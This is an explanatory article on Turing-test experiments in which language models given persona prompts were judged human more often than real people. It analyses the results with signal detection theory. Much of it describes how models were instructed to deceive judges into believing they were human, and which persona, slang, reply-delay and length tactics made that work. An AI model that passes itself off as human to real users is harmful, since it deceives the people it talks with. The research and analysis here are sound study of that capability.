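# When machines are judged more human than humans: how to read the results

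## The imitation game and what counts as "more human than human"

In the imitation game, or Turing test, a judge converses by text and must say which of two partners is human, or whether a single partner is. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. For most of the time since then, people argued about whether a machine could ever do as well in it as a person. In some recent experiments, judges picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Similarly, in some studies of faces, people called computer-generated faces real more often than they did photographs.

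Taken literally, "more human than human" makes no sense, because nothing can be more human than a person. How, then, can a machine beat people at passing for human?

The score in an imitation game counts judges' verdicts. Each verdict is a guess, based on the text on a screen and the judge's idea of how people and machines write. The human participant has no way of proving through a keyboard that they are human. If the judge's idea of how people write is wrong in some respect, a machine may fit it better than a person does.

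### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the test with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. If asked about his hair, for example, the man might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help her, because the man can type the same words.

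A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. That comparison is his criterion, with no fixed percentage or time limit. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, a machine must also fool them in 30 to match the men.

The imitation game compares the machine with a human impostor. Most modern tests instead compare it with a person who is being honest, which is usually a harder standard because interrogators with any skill will catch a pretender more than half the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) brings back the human impersonator. It tests whether a machine imitates someone better than that person's friends do, with a judge who knows the person.

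Scholars disagree about whom Turing's machine should imitate. Some read his paper to mean that it should impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to the paper for a 2004 collection, thinks this unlikely, because a later passage gives the part of B to a man, and in 1952 Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. He also rejects the view of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges that the man-woman game is a red herring. Copeland reads the game as part of the scoring, because it sets the error rate that the machine has to match.

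A different passage of the paper has caused more trouble. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore win at least 30 per cent of its games. This was a forecast about computing around the year 2000, and Wellyanto and colleagues say explicitly that it is not part of the criterion. It would also be a poor pass mark, because an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is doing far better than chance.

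Even careful writers have confused Turing's forecast with the standard for passing his test. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) describes the forecast as a prediction that computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level". But Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, recounts that Turing said in a 1952 BBC discussion that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Unless he had changed his mind within two years, he cannot have regarded 70 per cent after five minutes as a pass.

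### One witness or two

Experimenters now use two main designs. In a three-party test, a judge talks to two witnesses (the usual word for those being judged), knowing that one is a human and the other a machine, and must pick the human. For example, the judge might ask both, in separate chat windows, what they did at the weekend. One describes a visit to a sister and a lost game of cards, and the other types "not much, slept lol". The machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the human. If judges guessed at random, the win rate would be about 50 per cent.

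In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one witness. After reading a reply like "not much, slept lol", the judge has to answer "human" or "AI" and can compare the reply only with a general idea of how people talk.

Turing described both arrangements. In the 1950 paper, he wrote that examiners already play the game "with the player B omitted" when they use an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. In the 1952 discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that would judge many times and would sometimes be dealing with a real man. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. This version needs the real men because without them a jury could answer "machine" every time and never be wrong, and there would be no human score to compare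 with the machine's.

Both designs have equivalents for faces and voices. A researcher can show one picture and ask whether it is a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image, which psychologists call a one-item or yes/no task. Or the researcher can show a real and a synthetic face together and ask which is real, which is called a two-alternative forced choice. With voices, the judge hears one clip or two. The parallel is imperfect because someone judging a face has only the picture, whereas someone judging a conversation chooses what to ask.

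The designs also support different conclusions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) point out that a three-party judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows how many of the witnesses are human. In a two-party test, with one judge and one witness, the judge can go wrong by calling everybody human. They conclude that people might easily mistake a machine for a human if it does well in a two-party test, but that a machine that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because an average of 50 per cent could include some judges who are reliably right and others who are reliably wrong. The three-party design is still a large improvement, because it prevents judges from calling every witness human.

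### Four claims behind one headline

"AI judged more human than humans" can stand for at least four findings. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Claim | A result that would support it | Hyperrealism? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges call the machine human more than half the time | "Human" in 60 of 100 conversations with the machine | Not on this evidence |
| Judges call the machine human as often as they call humans human | "Human" in 60 of 100 conversations with the machine and 60 of 100 with people | No |
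| Judges call the machine human more often than they call humans human | "Human" in 70 of 100 conversations with the machine and 60 of 100 with people | Yes |
| Judges prefer the machine to a human in a direct comparison | The machine chosen over the person in 60 of 100 three-party games | Yes |

Hyperrealism is the finding that people judge AI-made items human or real more often than genuine ones. Establishing it requires a comparison with genuine items, so a majority of "human" verdicts for a machine in a two-party test is not enough. Suppose trusting judges say "human" in 80 of 100 conversations with people and in 60 of 100 with the machine. The machine is judged human more than half the time, but less often than people are. If suspicious judges say "human" in only 30 of 100 conversations with people and in 40 of 100 with the machine, the machine is judged human more often than people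 are, even though most verdicts go against it. To account for this, psychologists measure sensitivity, which is how well judges separate AI from human, apart from criterion, which is their leaning towards one answer.

If judges say "human" equally often for machines and for people, the imitation has worked, at least on those judges and in the time they had. That is an impressive result, but the machine has only matched people.

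A direct comparison is easier to interpret because every vote for the machine is a vote against a person. Any win rate reliably above 50 per cent is therefore a case of hyperrealism. Jones and Bergen report such a rate, 73 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. The Turing test does not require a machine to do this well, and Jones and Bergen know of nobody who has proposed that a machine must outscore humans to pass.

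Hyperrealism also implies that judges can detect a difference between the machine and the person. If they could not, they would choose each about half the time. When they choose the machine well over half the time, and luck cannot account for it, they must be noticing some real difference and mistaking it for a sign that the machine is the human.

### People who failed the test

Three of the four claims depend on how often judges took the human witnesses for human, and we cannot assume that this figure is ever 100 per cent. At the first public contest, at least one judge took a human for a computer. Peter Seibel, a writer who followed the contest, explained that a machine passes if a judge takes it for a person, then added in brackets: "It's not clear what it means if a human is judged a computer" (Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*).

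The contest was the first for the Loebner Prize, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. According to Shieber, who served as a referee, ten judges without special expertise in computer science each spent about seven minutes talking to each of eight terminals. Each terminal was restricted to one topic. Six terminals ran programs and two were operated by people; faulty equipment had prevented two more human contestants from taking part. The judges each ranked the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line across the ranking to separate the terminals they thought were computers from those they thought were people.

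One of the two people was Cynthia Clay, a writer and Shakespeare enthusiast, whose topic was Shakespeare's plays. According to Shieber, three judges classified her as a computer, at least one of them because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare." Discover (1992) also gave the number as three. Seibel, who interviewed Clay and one of the judges, gave it as two, as did the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, in a letter that Shieber quotes. Three seems more likely, because Shieber was there and went through the misclassifications one by one, but either way, at least a fifth of the judges mistook her for a program. The accounts also differ on whether Clay or the other person, Lisette Gozo, was ranked the most human.

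Nothing in Clay's conversation, as Seibel reports it, sounds mechanical. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to keep herself amused. She warned them that it is bad luck to name *Macbeth*, and said that the s sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches made the character seem "snaky". Her knowledge counted against her because the judges believed that only computers know everything about a subject.

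Joseph Weintraub entered the program that did best under the topic "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges called it human, although much of its output was the judges' own sentences with the pronouns switched. Shieber thought the topic explained its success, since its nonsense could pass as whimsy. He compared it with PARRY, an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who tried to tell transcripts of PARRY from those of real patients did no better than chance, so they must have mistaken real patients for the program about as often as they mistook the program for a patient.

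The Boston organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were. As Shieber noted, a judge who followed that instruction could not call Clay a computer without also calling at least one program human, though a judge could call a program human without calling a person a computer. Epstein replied that two of the judges had ignored the instruction and marked only one terminal as human. In a three-party test, the two mistakes always occur together, because a judge who picks the machine as the human also judges the person to be the machine.

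The 1991 results also show how much the four claims can differ. On separate verdicts, Clay comfortably beat Weintraub's program. Seven or eight of the ten judges called her human, while five said the same of the program. When the judges ranked the people and programs against each other, both people finished ahead of all six programs on average. But according to Epstein's letter, three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had also ranked it above one or both of the real people.

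## What the conversation experiments found

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate comes from the first two of three studies that Jones and Bergen published together in May 2026. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. The first two used five-minute games, one with students and the other with paid online participants, and the third used fifteen-minute games.

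### The five-minute games

The students were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. The online participants were 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds in a random order, four as the judge and four as the human witness, so the judge and the human witness in each round came from the same group.

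The judge saw the two conversations side by side on a split screen and wrote first to each witness. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and nobody could send a second message before the other side had replied. After five minutes, or sooner if they were ready, the judge picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges didn't learn after a round whether they had been right. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge decided after about four replies from each witness.

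Most of the machine witnesses were large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to generate text. Jones and Bergen gave the main two, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, two prompts each. The shorter one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as the rules and recent news. The longer one, the persona prompt, also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. (The human witnesses had no character to play, and a later section discusses whether that was fair.) Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results are for the best combinations they had found. They also delayed the machines' replies, because an instant answer would have revealed the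 machine.

The experiment also included two weaker machines, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model, given the shorter prompt) and ELIZA (a chatbot from the 1960s). Each judge talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so no single gullible judge could push up its score.

The table gives the win rates in the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
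|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

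GPT-4.5 with the persona is the only machine that beat people in both groups. This is very unlikely to be luck. The margin of error for the students is about nine points either way, and even at the bottom of that range they chose the machine in 60 per cent of games.

Judges chose LLaMa with the persona over people in 56 per cent of games overall, but the rate differed between the two groups of judges. Prolific workers chose it in nearly two games out of three, while students chose it slightly less than half the time, which is close enough to 50 per cent to be chance. By the definition in the previous section, LLaMa was hyperreal to the Prolific workers but only a match for people to the students.

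GPT-4.5 won nearly three in four games with the persona prompt, but lost almost two in three without it. Students reliably picked the human over both models when the models had no persona. Prolific workers' results against the same two models were not reliably different from guessing, but with only about 70 games per model, a real difference of several points could easily have been missed.

Students were better judges than Prolific workers against every machine in the table. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, most students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy across the two groups.

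### Why they included ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user types and filling in ready-made templates. It is not obvious why anyone would compare it with a model from 2025.

A win rate of about 50 per cent is ambiguous, because judges produce it both when they try hard but cannot tell the machine from the person and when they are bored and click at random. ELIZA served as what psychologists call a manipulation check, since inattentive judges would choose it 50 per cent of the time too. Judges chose ELIZA in only 23 per cent of games, significantly less than half in both groups, so most of them must have been paying attention.

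ELIZA also served as a check on how easily participants mistook a simple program for a person. People have long attributed human qualities to very simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect, and this alone might explain a modern model's success. It is unlikely to explain the success of the two models with the persona, since both did far better than ELIZA. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did not do reliably better than ELIZA in either group.

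The check is coarse, because judges who can spot a crude program might still miss a subtle difference between LLaMa and a person. A win rate near 50 per cent cannot rule that out. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona depends much less on ELIZA, because judges guessing at random would not produce a win rate of 73 per cent. Judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s program, over a real person as the human in almost a quarter of its games, which is a little surprising. Some of them said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

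### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To test whether judges just needed more time, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 fifteen-minute games. Judges could not stop early, and the median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

| Machine witness | Win rate in fifteen-minute games |
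|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

Judges spotted ELIZA more often than before, but they still could not reliably pick the human over GPT-5 or LLaMa. GPT-5's lead over people is borderline. After Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests, the probability of getting a result at least this far from 50 per cent by chance was 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance. LLaMa's lead could easily be due to chance.

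The extra ten minutes may not explain the fall from 75.5 per cent to 59.3, because the model also changed and GPT-5 may have been worse at passing as human. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison, because the model, the persona and the source of the judges all stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 64.7 per cent to 55.6, a drop that could be due to chance in samples of this size. In an exploratory analysis of the five-minute studies, judges were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games, which also hints that time helps. But in the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the rest. Longer conversations may well shrink the machine's lead, but both models' win rates were still above 50 per cent in the fifteen-minute games.

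### The two-party tests that came first

The three-party studies followed several years of two-party tests. In 2023, Jannai and colleagues ran one as an online game. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or one of several language models. Players judged the person to be human 73 per cent of the time and the machine to be human 40 per cent of the time.

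Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, pointed out weaknesses in that game. The two-minute limit left little time for difficult questions. The players were judging each other, so they spent part of that time trying to show they were human. And without a weak program like ELIZA for comparison, there was no way to know how many players were paying attention.

The researchers ran their own test on a public website, with five-minute conversations and separate roles for judge and witness, and analysed 4,730 games. Judges called human witnesses human 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 with its best prompt 49.7 per cent. The rate for GPT-4's worst prompt was 6 per cent, but that prompt was used in only 18 games, because the software gave more games to the prompts that were doing well. The older GPT-3.5 never scored above 20 per cent, slightly below ELIZA's 22.

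The following year, Jones and Bergen repeated the test under tighter control in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They recruited 500 people from Prolific, randomly assigned them to be judges or witnesses, and let each play only one game. They used an adapted version of the previous year's best prompt. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and people 67 per cent.

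Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 passed, because its score was not significantly different from 50 per cent, while ELIZA's was far below that. They also reported that people did significantly better than GPT-4. In a two-party test, the human rate is a more informative comparison than 50 per cent, and GPT-4 fell 13 points short of it.

GPT-3.5's score is also odd, because it was statistically level with GPT-4's, although the same family of model had done worse than ELIZA a year earlier. The prompt, the model version and the judges all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which made the difference. This is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

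Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) then published the study under the same title with an added replication, in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o, given the same prompt. This time judges called the machine human 77 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for people, a lead that the researchers describe as slight.

| Two-party test | Machine called human | People called human |
|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2023 (several models) | 40% | 73% |
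| Public website, 2023 (GPT-4, best prompt) | 49.7% | 66% |
| Prolific workers, 2024 (GPT-4) | 54% | 67% |
| Undergraduates, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 77% | 71% |

GPT-4o's 77 per cent here and its 21.6 per cent in the three-party studies can both be correct, because the tests differed in two ways. GPT-4o had a persona in the two-party test but not in the three-party studies. Judges in the two-party test could also call GPT-4o human without calling a person a machine, which judges in the three-party studies could not do. The next section shows how to put results from the two designs on a common scale.

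In all of these tests, judges took between a quarter and a third of real people for machines. People can be suspicious even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, and told them truthfully which it was. Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed it was an AI, but only 64 per cent of those who asked a person for advice believed they had talked to a person.

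GPT-4 outscored people before GPT-4o did. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts of such conversations, but could not ask questions, called the best version of GPT-4 human more often than they did the real humans.

### A machine that judges nearly always caught

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) reported a three-party test in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Of 37 judges who compared GPT-4-Turbo with a person, 36 identified the machine. Its win rate was therefore about 3 per cent, far below ELIZA's in San Diego.

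They set out to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. The judges came from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, but not from its computer science or philosophy departments, because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines. Each judge sat at a desk with two laptops, one for each witness, and had no time limit. At the end, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other.

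Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's man-woman game to find out how often a human impostor succeeds. Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. This is not significantly different from guessing, so in this sample Turing's benchmark was about the same as the usual 50 per cent, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of both.

Temtsin and colleagues thought the machine did badly compared with earlier studies because their judges had more time. Games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average, and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes. They concluded that a five-minute limit keeps judges from examining the witnesses properly. That was a reasonable suspicion in 2025, but judges in the later fifteen-minute study had about as long and still could not reliably identify the human.

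The prompt seems a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, answer in no more than two sentences, seldom ask questions and make frequent grammatical errors, and few students chat like that. The San Diego judges were also good at identifying GPT-4o when it had no persona, though their accuracy was well below 97 per cent. The remaining gap could be due to the older model, the unlimited time or the laboratory setting, but nobody has varied these one by one. Temtsin and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but we can infer little from it about how the model would have done with a better one.

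### Tests of newer models

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are old by late-2026 standards. The most recent model in any of these imitation games is ChatGPT 5.2. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested it in Finland in May 2026. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language.

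In their game, unlike the American ones, everyone was a judge and a witness at the same time. The judge typed a question, saw the human's and the machine's answers together, and said which was human. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three such questions. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, far longer than in San Diego, although judges asked only about five questions on average.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain. The model met their preregistered standard, that judges should do no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because with so few verdicts the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time. The experiment also didn't include ELIZA as a comparison, so it didn't show whether judges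 could catch a poor imitation. The result suggests parity between the model and humans, with no sign that judges preferred the machine.

The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt, rather than inventing a character themselves. The resulting character was a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually, hesitates, forgets details and avoids sounding too perfect. The researchers added only an instruction to keep each answer about as long as the human's. They acknowledge that this may have helped the machine by removing length as a clue.

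People can still tell newer models from humans in some settings. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. People identified the source more often than chance for both models, though less often for GPT-5. They could not ask follow-up questions, so the study did not test conversation.

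### What Jones and Bergen conclude

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-5 all pass a standard three-party Turing test when given the persona prompt, but they do not claim that the models pass without it. They also conclude that current systems can "effectively imitate people in short interactions".

The researchers argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the result. Every AI system depends on some human instruction, including ELIZA, whose rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as the prompted models did, without a prompt. But the researchers do think it matters that the models needed so much guidance. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work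 out what that takes. The Finnish test suggests that this limitation may already be fading, since ChatGPT 5.2 worked out a serviceable persona when asked.

Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness that offers at most some evidence about intelligence, to be weighed alongside other kinds. Their judges had no special training, no reward for being right and no chance to learn from feedback. Experts in AI or psychology might do better, as might judges with money at stake or several hours to talk. Jones and Bergen also warn that the results could change quickly, because judges will revise their ideas about how machines and people write as they spend more time with both.

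## Separating the ability to tell from the tendency to say "human"

A judge in a two-party test may say "human" because the witness seemed human, or because the judge says "human" to nearly everybody. The share of "human" verdicts that a machine receives reflects both. To measure how well judges can spot the machine, we have to separate that ability from their tendency to favor one answer.

Radiologists once had the same problem. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked that they sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. Part of the reason, according to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), was that some radiologists were more willing than others to report disease. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures the ability to detect something separately from the willingness to report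 it.

### Two overlapping humps and a cut-off

Suppose a judge scored how machine-like each witness seemed by the end of a conversation. A misspelt complaint about a landlord might lower the score, and a neatly organised answer might raise it. Scores would vary between conversations because some people write stiffly and some questions suit the machine. If we plotted the scores from many conversations, the people would form one hump and the machines another.

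If judges can tell machines from people to some degree, the machines' hump sits further towards the machine-like end. The humps usually overlap, though, and a witness in the overlap could be either. The judge therefore needs a cut-off, and says "AI" whenever the number is above it. A suspicious judge has a low cut-off and a trusting judge has a high one. Four things can then happen:

| | Judge says "AI" | Judge says "human" |
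|---|---|---|
| The witness is an AI | Hit | Miss |
| The witness is a human | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of AIs that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people that the judge calls AI. We need only these two rates, because the rest of the AIs are misses and the rest of the people are correct rejections.

A judge who lowers the cut-off for saying "AI" will catch more AIs (hits) but also mistake more people for AIs (false alarms). The judge can get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the humps for AIs and people overlap less.

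### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations, the usual measure of a hump's width. We can't observe a judge's impressions directly, but we can calculate this distance from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate if we assume that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide.

The calculation uses a function called z, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for calculating z.

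The two measures are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two humps. It is zero if the judge favors neither answer, positive if the judge is reluctant to say "AI", and negative if the judge says it readily.

For example, suppose one judge says "AI" for 84 per cent of AIs and 16 per cent of people. Then d' is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. A more trusting judge says "AI" for only 50 per cent of AIs and 2 per cent of people. This judge's d' is also about 2, but c is about 1. If half the witnesses are AIs, the first judge is right 84 per cent of the time and the trusting judge only 74 per cent. The trusting judge scores lower because of where they put the cut-off, not because they are worse at spotting machines.

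### What GPT-4's 54 per cent meant

In the 2024 two-party test, judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and people human 67 per cent. The hit rate, how often judges correctly called GPT-4 a machine, was therefore 46 per cent. The false-alarm rate, how often they called a person a machine, was 33 per cent.

d' = z(46%) − z(33%) = −0.10 − (−0.44) = 0.34

c = −0.5 × [−0.10 + (−0.44)] = 0.27

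Judges could tell GPT-4 from a person a little, and they leaned towards "human".

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because it met the 50 per cent mark, but meeting that mark did not show that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person. Judges' d' is zero only when they call the machine and people human equally often, and a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and people would arise by chance with a probability of only 0.017.

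In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen called matching the human rate a "more stringent test", but worried that it might be unfair because the machine has to deceive while people only have to be honest. That may well make the machine's task harder, but if judges still call people human more often, they can tell the difference to some extent.

The same calculation works for the other two-party tests.

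| Two-party test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2023 (several models) | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Public website, 2023 (GPT-4, best prompt) | 50.3% | 34% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Prolific workers, 2024 (GPT-4) | 46% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Undergraduates, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 23% | 29% | −0.19 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity falls from each test to the next, but the judges, prompts and time limits changed along with the models. The undergraduates were the least accurate judges and also had the strongest tendency to say "human". That tendency explains much of GPT-4o's high "human" rate.

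The value of c depends on the machine as well as the judges. Judges in the 2024 test did not know whether they would meet GPT-4 or ELIZA, so they presumably used the same cut-off for both. But against ELIZA, d' was 1.21 and c was −0.17, a slight leaning towards "AI". The sign changed because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the humps, and ELIZA's hump is further from people's than GPT-4's is. Most of the other machines in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test were easier to spot than their best version of GPT-4, which may be why they reported a general bias towards "AI" verdicts even though c for that version is positive.

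### Putting three-party results on the same scale

A judge in a three-party test can compare the two witnesses and pick the less machine-like one as the human, so the judge doesn't need a cut-off. The judge will be right whenever the machine seems more machine-like than the person.

The judge now has two varying impressions instead of one. If they vary independently, the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one does, or about 1.41 times. The centres of the humps are still d' apart, so the proportion of correct choices depends on d' divided by √2. Turned round, this gives the formula for a three-party test:

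d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The proportion correct is 100 per cent minus the machine's win rate. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, judges picked the human in 69 of 254 games, or 27.2 per cent. Since z(27.2%) is −0.61, d' is about −0.86. The table gives the rest of the results from Jones and Bergen, combining the two groups of judges in the five-minute games.

| Machine witness | Game length | Win rate | d' |
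|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 72.8% | −0.86 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59.3% | −0.33 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56.3% | −0.22 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 55.6% | −0.20 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38.2% | +0.42 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 35.5% | +0.53 |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23.3% | +1.03 |
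| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21.6% | +1.11 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 16.8% | +1.36 |

GPT-4-Turbo, which 36 of 37 judges caught in New Zealand, would come far below all of these, with a d' of about 2.7.

LLaMa's five-minute d' was −0.54 among Prolific workers and +0.16 among students. The students' figure is compatible with zero, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance, so the combined figure of −0.22 describes neither group.

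The formula also lets us compare results across the two designs. GPT-4's d' of 0.34 in 2024 means that judges in a three-party test would pick the human about 59 per cent of the time. GPT-4's win rate would therefore be about 41 per cent, even though it was judged human 54 per cent of the time in the two-party test.

GPT-4o's scores of 77 per cent in one design and 21.6 per cent in the other convert to −0.19 and +1.11. If the theory is right, the difference in design cannot explain the gap that remains after conversion. The most likely explanation is the persona, which GPT-4o had only in the two-party test, though the judges were also partly different.

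### Negative sensitivity

Judges call a machine human more often than they call people human exactly when d' is negative. If they call the machine human more often, they call it AI less often than they call people AI, so the hit rate is below the false-alarm rate. A lower rate always has a lower z, so d', which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), is negative. Each step also works in reverse, so a negative d' always means that judges called the machine human more often.

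In a three-party test, a machine win rate above 50 per cent means that judges were right less than half the time, so z of their proportion correct is negative.

The cut-off plays no part in this. Suppose judges took a two-party test with the same sensitivity, −0.86, that they showed against GPT-4.5. The theory predicts these results for different cut-offs:

| Judges | c | Machine called human | People called human |
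|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | −1 | 28% | 8% |
| Neutral | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Trusting | +1 | 92% | 72% |

The machine's score ranges from 28 to 92 per cent but is always higher than the people's. If we saw only the 28 per cent score, we might think the machine had failed badly.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the same point about language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A bias towards "human" shifts the criterion equally for every text, so it cannot make human texts seem more machine-like than AI texts. If sensitivity is below zero, the judge must, on average, find AI texts more human-like than human texts.

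Stanislaw and Todorov note that a negative d' can also arise by chance in a small sample, or through response confusion, where people mean one answer and give the other. Neither explains the result for GPT-4.5. With 254 games, the margin of error runs from about −1.1 to −0.6, well below zero. The judges who chose GPT-4.5 over a person also correctly chose the person over ELIZA or GPT-4o in more than three-quarters of those games, so they evidently understood what each answer meant.

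GPT-5's −0.33 is as borderline as its win rate, with a margin of error that runs from about −0.6 almost to zero.

### Seeing no difference and reading it backwards

Neither a zero nor a negative d' is good for anyone hoping to catch machines, but only a d' of zero means that the verdicts contain no usable information about which witness is the machine. A negative d' means that the verdicts do contain information but are misleading, because judges call machines human more often than they call humans human.

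In the Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2, for example, d' was near zero, at about 0.05 without the undecided verdicts. The judges did no better in the assessments they made after each question. Segersven and Henttonen counted 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided.

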